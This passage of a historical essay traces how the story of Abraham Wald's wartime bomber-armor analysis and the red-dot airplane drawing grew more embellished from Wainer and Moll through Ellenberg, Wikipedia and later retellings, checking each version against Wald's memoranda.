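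Casselman suggests that Stigler's letter may have prompted all the later comment, but the dates make this doubtful. Wainer's paper appeared in its journal's second issue that year, and academic papers usually take months to reach print, so he had probably finished it before he could have read the letter. Stigler and Wainer could both have taken the story from Wallis's rejoinder, or from Mangel and Samaniego's 1984 article.

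According to Sweetman, Wainer kept using the story in lectures and books in the late 1990s, along with a very simple drawing of a plane. Martin Grandjean, who made the current version of the red-dot drawing, also points to a simpler picture that Wainer published in 1997. Neither of them mentions whether Wainer presented the drawing as his own or as Wald's. If he attributed it to Wald, claim 4, that Wald plotted the hits on a drawing, was circulating by 1997. The claim would still need an earlier source, because the memoranda contain no picture and Wallis doesn't mention one in his passage about Wald's work.

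### Red dots on a transport plane

Cameron Moll first made the red-dot drawing as a slide for web designers. He explains in *Abraham Wald and the airplane diagram with red bullet holes* that he came across Wald's story in the early 2000s, while giving conference talks about problem solving. He knew of no picture to go with it. Around 2005 he "hastily plotted fictitious red dots" on an outline of a plane, which he now thinks was a commercial cargo aircraft.

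Liu found what may be the drawing's first appearance, on slide 18 of a talk Moll gave in Dallas on September 22, 2006. The slide illustrated the lesson "Good designers fix problems. Great designers prevent them." Liu thinks the plane is a Douglas C-47, a military transport. He got the identification from an AI model and checked it only by eye, but Casselman supports it. In his 2016 column, Casselman picked a C-47 as his favorite among the unsuitable aircraft on websites about Wald. He was probably looking at Moll's picture, since the Wikipedia version of the drawing did not exist yet.

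Sweetman believes that the red-dot drawing developed from Wainer's simple one, but he gives no evidence of a link, and Moll's own account suggests otherwise. Moll could still have read a version of the story that came originally from Wainer. Moll doesn't name his source, but he describes Wald as having "plotted bullet holes on aircraft," so he may have found claim 4 there. However, he wrote this account long after making the slide, and his own picture could have influenced his memory of the story.

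### Wald and the British

The mathematician John D. Cook told the story on his blog in January 2008. In his version, which has no foolish officers, the British ask Wald where to add armor to their bombers, and he recommends the places with no damage. Cook says only that the advice "seems backward at first," then explains it, including Wald's assumption that gunners could not aim at a particular part of a plane.

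One reader asked for a source, and another supplied a reference to Wald's memoranda, which don't support the British setting. A third had heard the story many times, but always about the US Navy. Someone asked whether more bombers came back once they had the new armor, and nobody answered.

The journalist Kevin Drum told a British version too, in Mother Jones' *Counterintuitive World* in September 2010. In his version, the Royal Air Force is losing planes to anti-aircraft fire, and Wald advises putting armor on the areas that, on average, have no holes. Drum also ran Moll's picture with credit, which later mattered more than what he wrote about Wald.

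A year later, Marginal Revolution's *The Importance of Selection Effects* (2011) repeated Cook's opening two sentences almost word for word and added a third: "The RAF was initially confused." Cook's version had not mentioned any confusion. The new sentence set up a puzzle, because the post then asked readers whether they could explain Wald's advice.

There is no evidence that Wald worked with the British. A writer may have mistaken American heavy bombers for British ones because they flew to Germany from bases in England and returned there.

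### Ellenberg's scene

The best-known telling opens Jordan Ellenberg's *How Not to Be Wrong*. Ellenberg (2014) imagines a student asking her teacher when she will ever use the mathematics she is learning, and offers Wald as the answer. In his scene, the military come to the SRG with data on American planes back from "engagements over Europe," which have more holes in the fuselage than in the engines. The officers assume the armor belongs where planes get hit the most, and want to know how much more to put there. Wald replies that it should go where the holes aren't, on the engines.

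Wallis's rejoinder supports the claim that the officers were inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, but it doesn't support the accounts of the visit, the question about how much armor to add, or Wald's reply. Ellenberg also says the mathematicians' job was to find the best amount of armor, enough to protect the planes without making them too heavy. The memoranda don't contain that calculation.

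The figures in his table of bullet holes per square foot match the number of holes in Wald's Part V example divided by the area of each part of the plane.

| Part | Wald's holes | Wald's area (sq ft) | Holes per sq ft | Ellenberg's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 39 | 35 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 78 | 45 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 31 | 20 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Other parts | 54 | 30 | 1.80 | 1.8 |

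All four numbers match, which can't be a coincidence. Wald called the example hypothetical, but in Ellenberg's chapter the same numbers are data that officers brought from the air war in Europe. This is the clearest case of an invented detail in the story's history, because both the original and the altered version survive.

Ellenberg's table also misleads readers about the number of holes per plane. Wald's 202 holes are the total for all 359 returning planes, an average of just over half a hole per plane. But Ellenberg writes that the planes were "covered in bullet holes," and a reader who thinks his table describes one aircraft of the size in Wald's example would picture about 200 holes in it.

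Ellenberg still gets the statistics right. He uses holes per square foot rather than raw counts, which avoids the mistake of armoring the fuel system. He makes clear that the engine holes count as missing only if the damage was spread evenly. He leaves Wald's formulas out of an introduction, but tells readers that Wald used them and shows a page of them.

Ellenberg imagines that every hit on an engine brings the plane down, so the returning planes have no engine holes. He considers two explanations for such a pattern, that German bullets happened to miss the engines every time or that the engines are fatally vulnerable, and finds the second far more sensible. His choice is reasonable, but Wald used much the same extreme case to show that the holes alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

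### How much of the embellishment was Ellenberg's

Sweetman calls Ellenberg's book "Ground Zero" for the embellishment of Wainer's story, but the wider story was already being embellished before the book appeared. Stigler's 1989 version had the military making the mistake, and Moll had drawn his dots by 2006. In 2008, Cook wrote that Wald recommended armor for the undamaged places, and StrategyPage claimed that the new armor brought more bombers home.

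But Sweetman has a good case about the details. The officers' question, the figures from Europe and the quick adoption of Wald's advice all appear in Ellenberg's chapter in *How not to be wrong*, and later writers repeat them. A shortened version on the Royal Institution's website spread the scene further. It leaves out the table and cuts the words "on the engines" from Wald's reply, leaving only the rule about putting armor where the holes aren't.

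Hollings (2021), in *How the Allies used math to save bomber crews during WWII*, links to both versions, and some of his additions look like misreadings of them. He writes that official documents described some bombers as looking like "swiss cheese." He doesn't identify the documents, but Ellenberg had written of a "thoroughly Swiss-cheesed fuselage," and Hollings links to the Royal Institution's page in the sentence before his claim. He also reports that hard data showed the fuselage and wings taking hits at nearly twice the rate of the engines. In Ellenberg's table the ratio is about 1.6, and it is based on Wald's hypothetical numbers.

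Hollings says the planes were B-29s, the large American bombers that attacked Japan. B-29s first flew in combat in June 1944, after the date usually given for Wald's memoranda, and they didn't bomb Germany. Hollings may have got the idea from the Royal Institution's page, which has a photograph of a B-29 at the top, but the institution updated the page in 2022 and could have added the photograph then.

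### The drawing on Wikipedia

On November 12, 2016, a Wikipedia editor called McGeddon uploaded a new version of Moll's picture, with the dots on a drawing of a Lockheed PV-1 Ventura, a twin-engine American patrol bomber. In the file's description, which the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange reproduces, McGeddon says the dots are roughly based on those in Drum's article. On March 21, 2021, Grandjean turned the picture into a vector file, which stays sharp at any size. Liu credits this step to McGeddon, but the description names Grandjean. Millions of people have seen the dots, which are rough copies of ones Moll made up for a talk.

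The Ventura is a poor choice for the drawing. Sweetman points out that it spent nearly all its career hunting submarines and attacking ships for the Navy, and was not a type that the Germans shot down in large numbers over Germany. The plane in Wald's Part V also has two engines, but nothing connects him with the Ventura.

Liu adds that the dots cover the fuel tanks near the middle of the plane, which the Luftwaffe considered the weakest spot. His evidence is indirect. The German poster that names the most sensitive area is about the four-engine B-24. The German handbook doesn't show the Ventura's tanks, so he infers their position from the Lockheed Hudson, a related plane.

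The empty areas are a bigger problem. The drawing has dots on the wings, the tail and the middle of the body, but none on the engines. Taken literally, and assuming that hits landed everywhere, this means that a hit on an engine was always fatal. In Wald's Part V example, an engine hit brings the plane down 39 percent of the time. Even the most dangerous hit in any of his examples, a cannon shell in the engine area, brings it down 53.4 percent of the time.

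An accurate drawing of the data in Part V would have 202 dots, with 39 of them on the engines, where they would be about two-thirds as dense as on the rest of the plane. Few people would notice that difference by eye, which is why Wald needed the areas and the arithmetic. Moll's drawing works well as a teaching aid because it exaggerates the difference enough to make it obvious, but it also makes the officers look much more foolish than an accurate one would.

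By 2018 some writers were treating the picture as part of the wartime work. *How To Armor Aircraft* (2018) says that researchers plotted the hits "on this diagram" and that the Center for Naval Analyses then recommended armor for the red areas. Hollings's caption calls the drawing a record of holes in returning B-29s, although a B-29 has four engines and the plane in the drawing has two. Michelsen says Wald's helpers "came up with" the graphic, although the caption directly below calls the damage pattern hypothetical.

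That caption, which Michelsen took from Wikipedia, has mistakes of its own. According to the caption, a similar plane survived an engine hit 60 percent of the time and a hit to the fuselage or fuel system closer to 95 percent of the time. The fuel system figure in Part V is 85 percent, and all these numbers are hypothetical.

The credit for the idea has changed too. In 2023 the file's description credited Moll, but the caption Michelsen uses attributes the picture to US Air Force "hit plots" and cites one of an F-4 Phantom published in 1991. Such plots exist, and a commenter on *examine your assumptions* dates a dotted drawing of the F-4 to Robert Ball's 1985 textbook, so engineers were marking hits on outlines of aircraft well before Moll. But Moll made up his dots without knowing of any earlier picture of Wald's story, and McGeddon worked from Moll's picture. The credit to Moll was more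 accurate, and the new one makes it easier to mistake the drawing for a military record.

### The story in recent versions

Some retellings draw on a different picture. Now I Know shows two planes side by side, one shaded to show damage, and says Wald "put together a crude before-and-after diagram." Casselman listed its headline in 2016, and it is probably the site he mocked for presenting its picture as Wald's own sketches. Outlook India likewise says Wald penciled damage onto "cartoon pictures of aircraft."

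Other writers attach the story to a particular battle. Nautilus' *This WWII Story Made Us Better Thinkers*, an excerpt from a 2023 book by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, begins with the American raid on Schweinfurt on October 14, 1943. Of 291 B-17s, 77 were lost and only 33 came back undamaged. Simons and Chabris say Wald systematically studied damage to B-17s. The raid happened, but nothing in the memoranda connects Wald's work to it or to the B-17. His numbers don't resemble the raid's either, since in Part V about a tenth of the planes are lost and 60 percent return without a hit.

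Plus, the University of Cambridge's mathematics magazine, published its account, *Maths in a minute*, in May 2026. In it, the SRG itself examines the bombers and reaches the wrong conclusion before Wald, one of its members, spots the error. The table compares this version with four others.

| Retelling | Aircraft | Service | Who was wrong | What got armor, or should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now I Know (2016 or earlier) | Bombers | US military | Wald's superiors | Cockpit and tail |
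| Hollings (2021) | B-29 | "Allied forces" | Officials | Engines |
| Nautilus (2023) | B-17 | US Army Air Forces | Nobody, though readers may be | No particular part |
| Nye (2022, revised 2026) | No type given | Mainly the Navy | Navy officers | Mainly the engines |
| Plus (2026) | Bombers | Not named | The SRG | Wherever survivors had no hits |

The versions disagree about the tail. In Now I Know, the tail has no damage and gets armor, while in Plus it is one of the two most damaged parts. Each account matches the picture printed with it. Wald's examples can't show which version is right, because he never lists the tail as a separate part.

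The current version of Nye's article, which dates from February 2026, includes a correction. Nye writes that Wald worked out a technical way to estimate how dangerous a hit on each part was, rather than simply telling the Navy to armor the opposite areas, and he links to Casselman's column. But he keeps the rest of the story, in which Navy officers are about to armor the wrong parts, the engines get the armor, and more planes survive. He also lists the fuel supply among the most vulnerable parts, though in Part V its vulnerability is only average. Below the article, the website links to Hollings's version, which includes the B-29s.
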